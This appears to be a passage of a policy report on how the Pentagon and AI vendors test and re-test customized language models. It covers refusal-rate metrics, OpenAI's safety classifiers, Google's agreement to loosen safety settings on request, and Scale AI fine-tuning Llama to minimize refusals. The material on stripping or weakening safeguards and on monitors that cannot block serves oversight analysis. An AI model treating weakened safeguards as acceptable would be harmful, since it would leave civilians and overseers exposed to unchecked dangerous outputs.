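Version C is the best of the four models and the base model the worst if the goal is a minimal refusal rate. The original safety test reverses that order. A and B score the same on both measures, even though A does nearly all of the lawful work and refuses nearly all of the nerve-agent requests, while B does badly at both. A tester can tell them apart only by scoring lawful requests and nerve-agent requests separately, so someone has to sort the requests beforehand.

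An overall refusal rate is even less informative when the most dangerous requests are rare. If only two of the 200 requests concerned nerve agents, a model that went from refusing both to answering both would lower its overall rate by just one percentage point. A refusal rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, so it wouldn't reveal that a model confidently ranks the wrong targets.

Khlaaf told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means a model with few safeguards or none. That may be what the Pentagon wanted, but the disputed definition covers only how often the models refuse. A developer could supply a model that almost never refuses and still use separate filters to block certain requests, so testers would have to examine the model both with and without those filters.

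### OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack

OpenAI says it does run such filters. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published on February 28, 2026, a day after signing the classified deal, says the company retains "full discretion" over its safety stack. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers that check whether anyone is crossing its red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI says it isn't giving the Pentagon models with "guardrails off" or without safety training.

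Those assurances don't rule out a low-refusal Mission Model. A company could take a model with ordinary safety training, train it further to refuse much less, and still truthfully deny supplying either item on that list. Whether OpenAI has done this is unknown.

If the description is accurate, OpenAI has much more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, whose monitor couldn't block anything. But "full discretion" is OpenAI's own summary, and the contract language it published with the claim concerns what the Pentagon may use the models for and has no clause about who controls the safety stack. The Intercept (2026) noted in March that OpenAI had released only snippets and that outsiders couldn't verify its claims.

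At least some of the safeguards also didn't exist when the parties signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company "will build technical safeguards", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026), and Fortune (2026) described systems that OpenAI "plans to build". Earlier tests of commercial ChatGPT therefore couldn't have covered the complete classified system. Someone had to test the new safeguards once they were finished, and OpenAI's post gives no figure for how often they catch a prohibited request. That figure would help in judging a claim by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in a leaked memo quoted by The Decoder, that the contract is "80% safety theater". Neither side is neutral, because Anthropic is a competitor that had just lost the business and OpenAI is defending its own deal.

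Some of the red lines would be hard to test. In early March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on new wording that bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers, though Axios' *Scoop* reported that they had not yet formally signed it. A request to match phone locations with home addresses might be legitimate intelligence work or a violation, depending on whose phones they are and why the analyst is asking. A classifier given only the text of the request may not be able to distinguish the two. To measure how often it errs, testers would need realistic examples, and the Pentagon is the party that has them.

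The one testing requirement in the published language, which cites a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, calls for thorough testing under realistic conditions before the Pentagon deploys AI in any fully or partly autonomous system. It does not specify who should do the testing or what should happen when OpenAI changes something after deployment, and it does not seem to cover most intelligence analysis or report writing.

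The requirement may still matter more than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI argues that a cloud-only deployment can't power fully autonomous weapons because the model would need to run on the weapon itself. But The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out that a drone could receive targeting decisions from a cloud model over a server connection. If a contractor built such a system, testers would have to examine the drone, the connection and the model together, and OpenAI's tests of its own classifiers would be only a small part of that testing.

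The published contract language doesn't assign anyone to re-test OpenAI's safeguards after the company changes them. OpenAI is the obvious candidate for checking a new classifier, since it can run the old and new versions on the same requests. The Pentagon would also need to know about the change, because a stricter classifier might block legitimate work during an operation, while a looser one might allow requests that the old one blocked in the Pentagon's earlier evaluation. The published language doesn't require OpenAI to give notice of an update, though the unpublished part may.

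The question could come up often. In its case against Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that deployed models need "constant tuning" by their developers (Batt, 2026, *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic’s Fight*). Anthropic denied that it could alter Claude after deployment. The Pentagon's description seems to fit OpenAI's arrangement better, since OpenAI presents its ability to keep updating the classifiers as an advantage.

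Under the February 27 amendment, OpenAI engineers will at least be on site to help government staff set up and use the system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. They may see failures that Anthropic could have learned about only by asking. But helping people use a system is different from evaluating it, and an engineer under pressure to get it working may not measure how it has changed. OpenAI also promises that safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop" and will help improve the systems over time, but it doesn't explain whether they can insist on a new test or delay an update until they have done one.

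The same amendment has a section titled "System Oversight" that may contain the answer, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. This is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks, where one would expect such a section.

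### Google's agreement to adjust its settings

Google reached its own classified deal in April 2026, but there is less evidence about its terms. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the deal allows "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* noted that this came from a single anonymous source and that Google hadn't confirmed it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* later cited a separate source who confirmed that the deal covers all lawful use.

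Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to a report by The Information that Axios relays. This is the contract term most relevant to testing, and The Information is still the only source for it. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, publicly criticized the deal and wrote that Google "can't veto usage". Axios doesn't say whether he had seen the contract. Even if he is right that Google can't veto how the Pentagon uses a model, the company might still be able to object to a particular change in the settings. Google has said only that it still supports the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

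How much testing a change would need depends on what "safety settings" means. If it means the threshold at which a filter blocks an answer, Google's earlier tests of the model by itself would still be valid, but the system would need a new test because answers the filter used to block would now reach users. Google could prepare by testing Gemini with its filters off before delivery and giving the Pentagon the results, so officials would know roughly what a change would let through before they requested it. If the term also covers how Google trains the model to behave, each request could produce a new customized model, and the tests would have to start again.

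The reported terms don't specify who must re-test in either case, but Google's suggest a different division of labor from OpenAI's. OpenAI claims the right to decide on changes and has the tests that would show their effects. Under Google's contract, an official could apparently order a change without seeing any evidence of its effects, while Google, which could produce that evidence, would be carrying out the order. Google would need either a duty to measure the effects or the right to insist on measuring them, and no public account of the deal mentions either.

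One advantage of Google's arrangement is that an official who asks for a looser filter knows it has changed and can arrange a test. Under OpenAI's terms, the Pentagon might find out about a change only when the system starts to behave differently.

### ChatGPT Mil

Far more people are likely to use OpenAI's customized product for unclassified work. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon announced that it was adding OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, which had started in December 2025 with a military version of Gemini. The platform already had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Staff may use ChatGPT Mil for sensitive but unclassified information, and most of the work is likely to be routine paperwork in personnel,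 logistics and contracting.

In that setting, a model is more likely to get a figure in a contract wrong than to help someone make a nerve agent, so a re-test should give more weight to accuracy. The Pentagon described ChatGPT Mil as a familiar commercial product "tailored to warfighter needs", which could mean anything from new system instructions to further training. Quiroz-Gutierrez's report doesn't identify what OpenAI changed or who tested the result.

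OpenAI won't train its models on the data users enter, so their prompts won't gradually change how the model behaves. That removes one reason for re-testing. But OpenAI can still replace the model with a newer one, and with so many people on the platform, even a small increase in the error rate would cause many additional mistakes.

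## Open-weight models fine-tuned by defense contractors

OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of their leading models, so a customer that wants to modify one has to go through the developer or its service. A contractor can modify an open-weight model without involving the developer, which may never see the modified version. The clearest public example is Defense Llama, which Scale AI built from Meta's Llama 3 and announced in November 2024. Scale supplies training data to AI companies and sells its own software to the military.

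### What Scale changed in Llama 3

Scale trained the model further with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024). In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. Scale's data for this step included military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and policies meant to match the Pentagon's rules for armed conflict and its ethical principles for AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people show the model what kind of answer they prefer. Scale used this to set the tone, with examples based on the intelligence agencies' style guides.

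Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery, said models kept refusing questions about warfare even after officials had set them up on secure networks for approved users. An officer who gets the reply "You should seek a diplomatic solution" in the middle of an exercise will slam the laptop closed, he said, so Scale had to "minimize those refusals". Scale could do this without asking Meta to retrain anything. This was more than a year before the disputed definition of OpenAI's Mission Models.

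Tadross showed DefenseScoop Defense Llama alongside another commercial model. When asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure with a civilian facility nearby, the other model apologized and declined to answer. Defense Llama gave a long answer that raised factors such as the target's hardness and its distance from the civilians. It also described Iran's tactics against coalition forces, which the other model refused to discuss.

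The demonstration is decent evidence that Defense Llama answers military questions that some commercial models won't, but it is poor evidence of what the fine-tuning did, because nobody identified the second model as Llama 3. A useful comparison would put the same questions to Llama 3 and Defense Llama, including some that both ought to refuse. Scale had the weights of both models, so it could have run that comparison at any time.

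### What Scale said about testing

Scale AI's announcement, *Defense Llama* (2024), describes the model's training data and writing style but no tests. On an undated product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, the company says it tests its customized models to ensure that they meet "performance, reliability, and safety requirements". It also says it has written benchmarks specific to the Defense Department, which check whether a model understands "domain knowledge and government terminology". The page has no scores, pass marks or sample questions.

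A benchmark of military knowledge is useful because fine-tuning can make a model less competent as well as less safe. But a model could score well on it and still help someone plan a poisoning. Scale's "safety requirements" might cover that risk, though the company doesn't explain what they are or who set them.

The training data also can't substitute for a test. A model trained on humanitarian law may learn to recite the rule of proportionality (that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage) without applying it to a particular strike. To find out, testers would have to give it cases in which the law forbids the attack and check whether it identifies those attacks as unlawful.

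Scale was probably better equipped than most contractors to do this work. The Pentagon's AI office had chosen it in early 2024 to develop a way of testing language models for military planning (The Intercept, 2024). Tadross said that Defense Llama grew partly out of Scale's testing and experiments with military partners. But Scale was helping to define good performance while selling a product that had to perform well. It could also have trained the product on material resembling its own benchmark, though there is no public evidence that it did.

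### An advertised answer that experts rejected

The only answer attributed to Defense Llama that outside experts have publicly examined in detail came from an advertisement on Scale's website. In it, a user asked which JDAMs, a type of guided bomb, an F-35B could use to bring down a reinforced concrete building while minimizing damage to its surroundings. The reply recommended three bombs weighing 500 to 2,000 pounds.

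The munitions experts whom The Intercept consulted considered the reply close to useless. Trevor Ball, a former Army bomb-disposal technician, pointed out that it gave the wrong warhead version and that the U.S. arsenal contains no 500-pound penetrator. The experts objected even more to the model answering at all, because the question assumed a JDAM without giving a reason and left out where the building was and what was in it.

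Scale replied that the image was meant only to show that a customized model can respond to military questions, and that it was "ridiculous" to treat a hypothetical example as the output of the deployed model. It then added the caption "for demo purposes only". Scale has a point, because an advertisement isn't a test result and the model may not have written the text. But someone at the company chose that reply as an example of a good answer, and apparently nobody who understood bombs checked it. If people without that expertise had also reviewed the answers used for training, the consequences could have gone beyond wrong facts about munitions, since experiments by Domingues and colleagues linked bad example answers to misbehavior on unrelated subjects.

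A civilian safety test would probably have scored a refusal higher, and a contractor trying to minimize refusals would have been satisfied with the reply. The experts wanted neither, because they would have expected a competent adviser to question the request. A test that scores only "answered" or "refused" can't give credit for questioning it.

The danger of such a reply depends on who reads it. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said that no U.S. targeting cell was using a model like this to choose weapons, and that anyone who proposed it would be ridiculed. N.R. Jenzen-Jones, who directs the consultancy Armament Research Services, was more worried about an analyst without munitions training, who would be less likely to question a wrong technical detail. Tadross expected the tool to let fewer people use more data and decide faster. That might also remove some of the people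 who would have caught the mistake. An operational test with the intended users could settle much of this. Scale didn't tell The Intercept whether customers were using the model as the advertisement showed.

### Meta's permission and its limited view

Meta's acceptable use policy had forbidden using Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, [and] espionage", as NDTV quotes it. On November 4, 2024, the day Scale announced Defense Llama, Meta made an exception for U.S. defense agencies and their contractors. More than a dozen of them received access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024).

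By then, according to DefenseScoop, Scale had been working on its model for about a year, and some users in combatant commands could already access it on classified networks. So at least part of the customization came before the public exception, though Meta may well have given Scale permission privately. Scale called the project a collaboration with Meta, and Meta's chief strategy officer praised their partnership in the announcement. The announcement doesn't make clear what Meta contributed, and Meta declined to comment to The Intercept. Meta's engineers could have tested the finished model, but nothing Scale published shows that they did. Meta was also an investor in Scale (Fortune, 2024), which presumably made it easier for Meta to ask for test results and gave it a financial reason not to be too critical of them.

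Both the ban and the exception concern what people may use Llama for, so an agency can't infer from compliance that a modified version works safely. Meta also had limited means of enforcing them. DefenseScoop noted recent reports that researchers linked to China's army had adapted Llama for a tool with possible military uses, even though the policy prohibited it.

The companies Meta admitted had very different uses for Llama. Oracle was adapting it to summarize aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Lockheed Martin put it into a tool that more than 40,000 of its employees were already using to process large collections of documents. Testers of a maintenance tool should look mainly for errors such as wrong part numbers and skipped warnings, and whether the model will discuss bombs should hardly concern them.

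Meta was also working with Anduril, according to Deccan Herald. Anduril makes drones and other weapons, and the software that coordinates them. If it connected a model to that software, testing the model by itself would be a small part of the re-testing needed. Meta couldn't have written one re-test to suit all these companies.

### NVIDIA and Reflection AI on classified networks

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with eight companies for classified networks gave open-weight models a more direct route into the Pentagon. Two of the companies, the chipmaker NVIDIA and a startup called Reflection AI, were included largely for their open models. Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Defense Llama had been on classified networks since at least 2024, so he may have meant that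 the Pentagon was now dealing directly with the developers of open models.

That could involve the developer again. In its official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the War Department said that the eight companies would provide resources to deploy their products on networks for secret and more highly classified data. NVIDIA's engineers might therefore see how a customized model performs, which Meta's perhaps never did. But the announcement doesn't name any models, mention testing, or specify who may modify what the companies supply. Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still finalizing their contracts.

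TechSpot reported that Reflection had not released a model when the Pentagon announced the deal. Any evaluation done by then must have used an unreleased model, and outside researchers had nothing to check. Reflection unveiled its first model, Beam, only in October. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports the company's claim that Beam scored about as well in its own benchmark tests as GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that already had a successor. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, puts the release on October 16 and ranks Beam tenth among open-weight models on an index of general ability. Neither result measures how the model handles dangerous requests or how it changes after fine-tuning.

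NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that open source enhances safety and security, and Reflection argues in its mission statement that more researchers can find vulnerabilities when a system is open to inspection. This is a good argument for the base model, once researchers have had time to look, but a much weaker one for a version that a contractor has fine-tuned and installed on a secret network, where only people with clearances can reach it. For example, the public can inspect Llama 3 but not Defense Llama, which Scale offers only in controlled government environments.

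### What NVIDIA asks of people who modify its models

In its model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large open model from June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) warns that building foundation or fine-tuned models into AI systems "requires additional testing using use-case-specific data". It recommends repeated tests of both the separate parts and the complete system before deployment. The advice is sound and fairly clearly aimed at whoever does the integration, but it is only advice and doesn't oblige a contractor to show anyone the results.

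NVIDIA's general license for open models comes closer to requiring re-testing. Anyone who disables or weakens a guardrail loses the right to use the model unless they provide "a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case", and a contractor could hardly know that its replacement was similar without testing both. The clause might cover fine-tuning that reduces refusals, but the wording leaves unclear whether trained refusals count as a guardrail "contained in the Model". NVIDIA would have trouble discovering a breach on a classified network.

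The current Nemotron models come under other licenses. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) lists the OpenMDW-1.1 license for Ultra and a separate Nemotron license for the smaller Nano and Super. The Nemotron license, last modified in December 2025, opens with a statement that users are free to create and distribute derivative works. An agency shouldn't assume that the guardrail clause protects it when a contractor delivers a modified Nemotron.

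### What comes with the weights

An integrator that has the weights on its own machines can run any test as often as it wants, without asking permission or showing anyone its classified prompts. It can test the model with the filters off, keep an exact copy of each version for later comparison, and examine the model's internal activity. It can also fix the problems it finds. The practical limit is hardware. Nemotron 3 Ultra needs at least eight of NVIDIA's recent data-center chips or sixteen older ones, and comparing it with a fine-tuned version requires running both.

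Published weights don't include the developer's tests or a record of how it trained the model. NVIDIA publishes more than most developers do, including training data and evaluation recipes that specify the prompts, settings and scoring rules. Its models can also run on networks with no outside connection. A contractor could therefore repeat many of NVIDIA's measurements under the same conditions before and after fine-tuning.

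The main benchmark table on the Ultra model card covers coding, reasoning, tool use, long documents and languages. Repeating those tests would show whether fine-tuning had damaged those abilities, but not whether it had made the model more likely to help with a nerve agent. To test for that, a contractor would need something else, such as a set of dangerous requests and someone qualified to grade the answers.

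NVIDIA also publishes a small model, Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety, that sorts text and images into 24 safety categories and can serve as a filter or as a judge in tests. A contractor shouldn't rely on it for both jobs, because a harmful answer it misses as a filter is likely to be one it misses as a judge. It would also need testing on lawful military requests, since a filter made for general use might treat an ordinary question about targeting as harmful.

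Monitoring is harder to replace. A developer that hosts its own model can notice a new jailbreak in one customer's traffic and protect the others. Contractors running separate copies on separate networks would each have to discover it or be told about it. If the developer publishes a corrected model, the fine-tuned copies don't change, and each contractor has to decide whether to repeat its customization and tests on the new version.

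A developer could do some of this work in advance by fine-tuning its own model to refuse less, testing it, and publishing the results with the weights. That would give contractors a rough idea of what to look for, although their training data might have different effects. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes these open-weight models as customizable, and researchers have since worked with a military-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b, so developers have good reason to expect this kind of modification.

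The government customer may get few of these advantages. Users reach Defense Llama through Donovan, Scale's platform, and neither the announcement nor the product page mentions giving agencies the weights. An agency limited to Donovan could send the model prompts and read its answers, but couldn't examine or repair the weights. It could download Llama 3 for comparison, but it would depend on Scale for any deeper work, much as it depends on the developer of a closed model. A Scale spokesperson told DefenseScoop that Defense Llama was also available for integration into command-and-control platforms and other military systems, which would put another contractor between Meta's tests and the people using the model.

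## What the Pentagon itself tests

The Pentagon developed its test procedures mainly for aircraft, missiles and other hardware that changes slowly and mostly in ways its engineers planned. The procedures assign responsibility for some re-testing, but the clearest rules are for weapons, and most of the customized models described so far aren't weapons.

### The testers and what they check

Developmental tests check whether a system meets its design requirements while engineers are still building it. The military services then run operational tests through organizations such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command.

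The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks the services' work. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam, according to an August 2026 letter from members of both armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, approves operational test plans for the largest programs, and judges the results. The CDAO, which signed the 2025 agreements with the AI companies, also issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, so it advises on how to check technology it also promotes.

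In 2023 these arrangements had obvious gaps for AI. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, a study for the Air Force published that year, noted that the Pentagon's general instruction on testing didn't discuss AI, and that its testing procedures weren't mandatory when the Pentagon bought a service instead of equipment. A model that runs in a developer's cloud looks a lot like a service, though the Pentagon may treat its prototype agreements differently. It may also have changed the instruction since. The study said that a model retrained in the field needs regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to check that what used to work still does. It also found that nobody below the Air Force secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to make the changes that testing AI required.

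Before software can run on a military network, it also needs an "authorization to operate". Like the FedRAMP authorization that Claude received, this is a security approval and doesn't show how well the program works. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that an authorization can take 12 to 18 months, by which time the developer may have replaced the model that the reviewers examined. (Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI.)

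In software development, checking the code a model writes can partly substitute for testing the model. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires the same or similar review and security testing as for human-written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If a developer swaps in a worse model, its code still has to pass those checks. Teams must also record which models and versions they used, which would help trace a fault to an update. Checking the output doesn't work as well for intelligence analysis, because checking a summary properly can take nearly as long as writing one.

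### The re-test rule for weapons

The Department of Defense's most explicit re-testing rule is in its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. After a weapon's initial operational test, "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification and validation, and test and evaluation). The aim is to make sure that a change hasn't degraded critical safety features.

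Testers must check the changed software with the best methods available, automate the work where they can, and look for any new "operating states". If the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs it, each new or revised state gets its own tests, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require another operational test of the whole system. The service that owns the weapon does the testing and must watch for other changes in the design or surroundings that call for more testing. The directive assigns no task to the company that trained the model, though a contract could.

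This procedure suits an air defense battery better than a language model. Engineers can list a battery's states, such as searching, tracking and firing, but a language model has no such list. Fine-tuning could change how the model ranks targets without adding a state. The sentence about "any further changes" should still cover fine-tuning, although the rule doesn't mention retraining and the word "appropriate" doesn't specify how much testing is required.

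Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ substantially from what the officials approved. If a language model were choosing the targets, replacing it with another company's model might well count as substantial. A routine update probably wouldn't, but someone would have to test the update to know how different it was. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, don't need these approvals but are still subject to the re-test rule.

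The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, autonomous cyber capabilities, or any system that isn't a weapon. It therefore doesn't apply to ChatGPT Mil or to software that summarizes intelligence reports. It probably doesn't apply to a model that helps a military unit break into computer networks either, even though that is among the more dangerous things a model could do.

Maven, Palantir's targeting software, is harder to classify. Kane and Chaudhry say U.S. Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that use autonomy to identify potential targets or prioritize selected ones, which is close to what Maven did. But Maven doesn't fire anything. If the Pentagon classifies it as ordinary software rather than part of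 a weapon, the re-test rule doesn't apply, even though a mistake in its output could lead to a strike on the wrong building.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets" (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV). The directive could still apply, because it also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions.

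The directive was apparently still in force in the fall of 2026, but it may soon change. A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish reprint of the Bloomberg report. The deadline would have fallen in early September, and no new version seems to be public. The military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor it. Whether a new directive keeps the re-test rule will matter more if the Pentagon moves toward such systems.

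### Fewer people to check the tests

Part of that rule relies on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to order tests, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has cut the director's office severely. His May 27, 2025, memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 service members and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

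The office previously had 94 employees, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), so it lost about half of them. Other counts suggest a deeper cut. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists authorized civilian positions that add up to 89 before the memo and 30 after it. The August letter, citing the same audit, gives 126 before and 30 after. Authorized positions can include vacant ones, which may explain some of the difference.

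GAO's table shows 45 positions by January 2026, so the office may have regained some staff. But the memo's total for civilians and service members together is also 45, and GAO's figure might include both.

The number of programs the office oversaw fell about 35 percent, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, so the workload shrank less than the staff did. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. According to the August letter, they also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months and had less access to secure rooms for classified work. The shortage of secure rooms could matter a good deal for AI, since the models that most need an independent check may be running on secret networks.

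The services kept testing after the cuts. Former officials told Defense One that shrinking the office might worsen its second opinions without making weapons less safe. This is plausible for a new version of a familiar missile, because the services have decades of experience with missiles. It is less reassuring for language models, because the services have little experience with them for the office to rely on. Kane and Chaudhry say the office hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

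As of February 2026, the office was also overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programs on a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. GAO was concerned that the services might be using the route to avoid operational tests. The route falls outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous weapons on any route, but there may be no outside office reviewing what a service counts as "appropriate" when it tests such a weapon.

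Congress has tried to reverse some of this. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. A separate spending law directed the office to report on how the reorganization had affected its work, but by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline. By the end of July the Pentagon had also taken the office's unclassified annual reports off its website, so outsiders can no longer easily find out what the office has tested.

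### What officials said about vetting the models

When the CDAO announced its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025, a reporter asked what it had done beforehand to show that their models could be trusted for military work. An official replied that the Pentagon "will assess both the opportunities and risks" while building prototypes, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. The official mentioned "risk management practices" but named no particular test, and declined to answer follow-up questions.

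Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the CDAO's predecessor, considered this a missed opportunity. He thought the official could have said the office would work with the companies to understand their testing. He said the Pentagon needs both the companies' internal results and the ability to run its own tests to use a model operationally with any confidence. It could do much more with the models' weights. Anthropic told DefenseScoop it doesn't share them, and the other three companies didn't respond.

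The official's reply is weak evidence that the Pentagon hadn't tested the models. Signing a prototype contract before testing can also be reasonable, since prototypes are built partly to find out whether something works. Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy later told a court about Pentagon evaluations, which fit the official's promise of future tests.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that even experiments carry risks, because outsiders might extract military data from a model fine-tuned on it. She also mentioned the antisemitic answers that xAI's Grok gave in 2025 after the company changed its system instructions. That change required no retraining, and a test of Grok under its earlier instructions would have missed the problem.

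Kane and Chaudhry accuse the Pentagon of relying on vendors' benchmarks, which seems to contradict Ramasamy's account. Their more careful claim is that the Pentagon can't independently evaluate generative AI at the scale it needs. That claim and Ramasamy's account could both be true if officials test each new model on some tasks but have too few people to cover the many ways units use it.

Almost no test results are public. The most recent that Kane and Chaudhry found are from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. These figures measure only object recognition, so they are of little use in judging Claude or the models that replaced it. The method suits re-testing, though, because the Corps could give a new version the same material and compare its score with those of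 the old version and the analysts. If the Corps has done this, it hasn't published the results.

### New models within 30 days

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy intended to get new models to the military much faster. A law firm's summary, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026), says future purchases must give the Pentagon access to the latest models within 30 days of public release. Kane and Chaudhry describe the rule as a requirement to adopt the models within that time. The difference matters because officials who have access to a model can still spend months evaluating it before anyone relies on it. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, a presidential memorandum in June required the Pentagon to deploy new models within a month, which seems to remove most of that time.

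The strategy also calls for less time on evaluation and security authorization. It set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any testing requirement not set by law. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so the board may be able to waive the directive's re-test rule. The directive's own waiver for urgent military needs covers only the senior approvals.

A 30-day limit leaves especially little time to test customized models. If the clock starts when a developer releases the public version and customization takes three weeks, testers have nine days left, minus the time it takes to install the model on a classified network. They would need to write their tests beforehand, and they could start earlier if the developer let them try the base model before its release. Otherwise they will probably run an automated benchmark, because an operational test, in which analysts use the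 model on realistic work, takes longer to arrange.

There is a case for hurrying when a new model is more accurate than the old one, because each month of testing prolongs avoidable mistakes. Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers needed to be removed. They would speed up security approval by making it provisional and monitoring the software afterwards, but would still require a separate evaluation of what the model can do. Security approval seems the right place to save time, provided that the Pentagon has people to do the evaluation.

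Another way to save time is to skip tests that a change couldn't have affected. Under a memo on counter-drone systems, the services are not to repeat a weapons safety review of the same system unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the Pentagon's announcement. This rule is sensible for a drone jammer, because engineers can usually work out what a new part will affect. It would work badly for fine-tuned models. The audit by Han and Takahashi found that a model's description was no substitute for measuring the damage, so testers would have to run at least a short test to learn whether a change was material.

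### What Congress asked for

The fiscal 2026 defense act has several provisions that could help. Kane and Chaudhry describe three of them:

- a sandbox, where officials could try out AI systems separately from real operations
- a cross-functional team to evaluate models
- a governance subcommittee to decide who is accountable for overseeing AI

They wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had missed its deadlines for all three and set up none of them. The team appears to be the one that section 1533 requires. Lee and colleagues write that its job includes developing frameworks for complying with ethical principles when the Pentagon develops or buys models. If the Pentagon does create the team, the team could be well placed to maintain a common set of tests and decide which changes require repeating them. But testing every update is much more work than writing a framework, and the team would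 need enough staff and computing power to do both.

The June presidential memorandum also ordered standardized testing methods, but according to Kane and Chaudhry it named no office to take charge of making models reliable and provided no money. They would place some of the testing in universities and federally funded research centers, which already do classified evaluation work. They also note that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published only draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models. The center may also be running classified tests, which its published work would not show.

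For autonomous weapons, however, section 917 of the Senate's version of the fiscal 2027 act would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and authority over operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would know how units use the weapons and could test them quickly, but it would have a strong interest in fielding the systems it judged. Congress tried to guard against this kind of conflict in 1983. The provision was not yet law in October 2026.

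### Training models on classified data

Until early 2026, commercial language models on classified networks could process secret documents but were not trained on them. In March, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans for companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centers, using a copy of the company's model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. Officials planned to start with a trial on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

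The plan is attractive because the model could learn things it couldn't learn from public sources, such as how a particular army has moved its missiles. But it makes re-testing much harder, because the developer's staff know the original tests best, and most of them couldn't enter the data center or read what the model writes there. The developer could send in its tests with an unmodified copy of the base model, and cleared staff could run both versions. Those staff would need permission to share at least the scores, or the developer wouldn't know whether the training had damaged its model.

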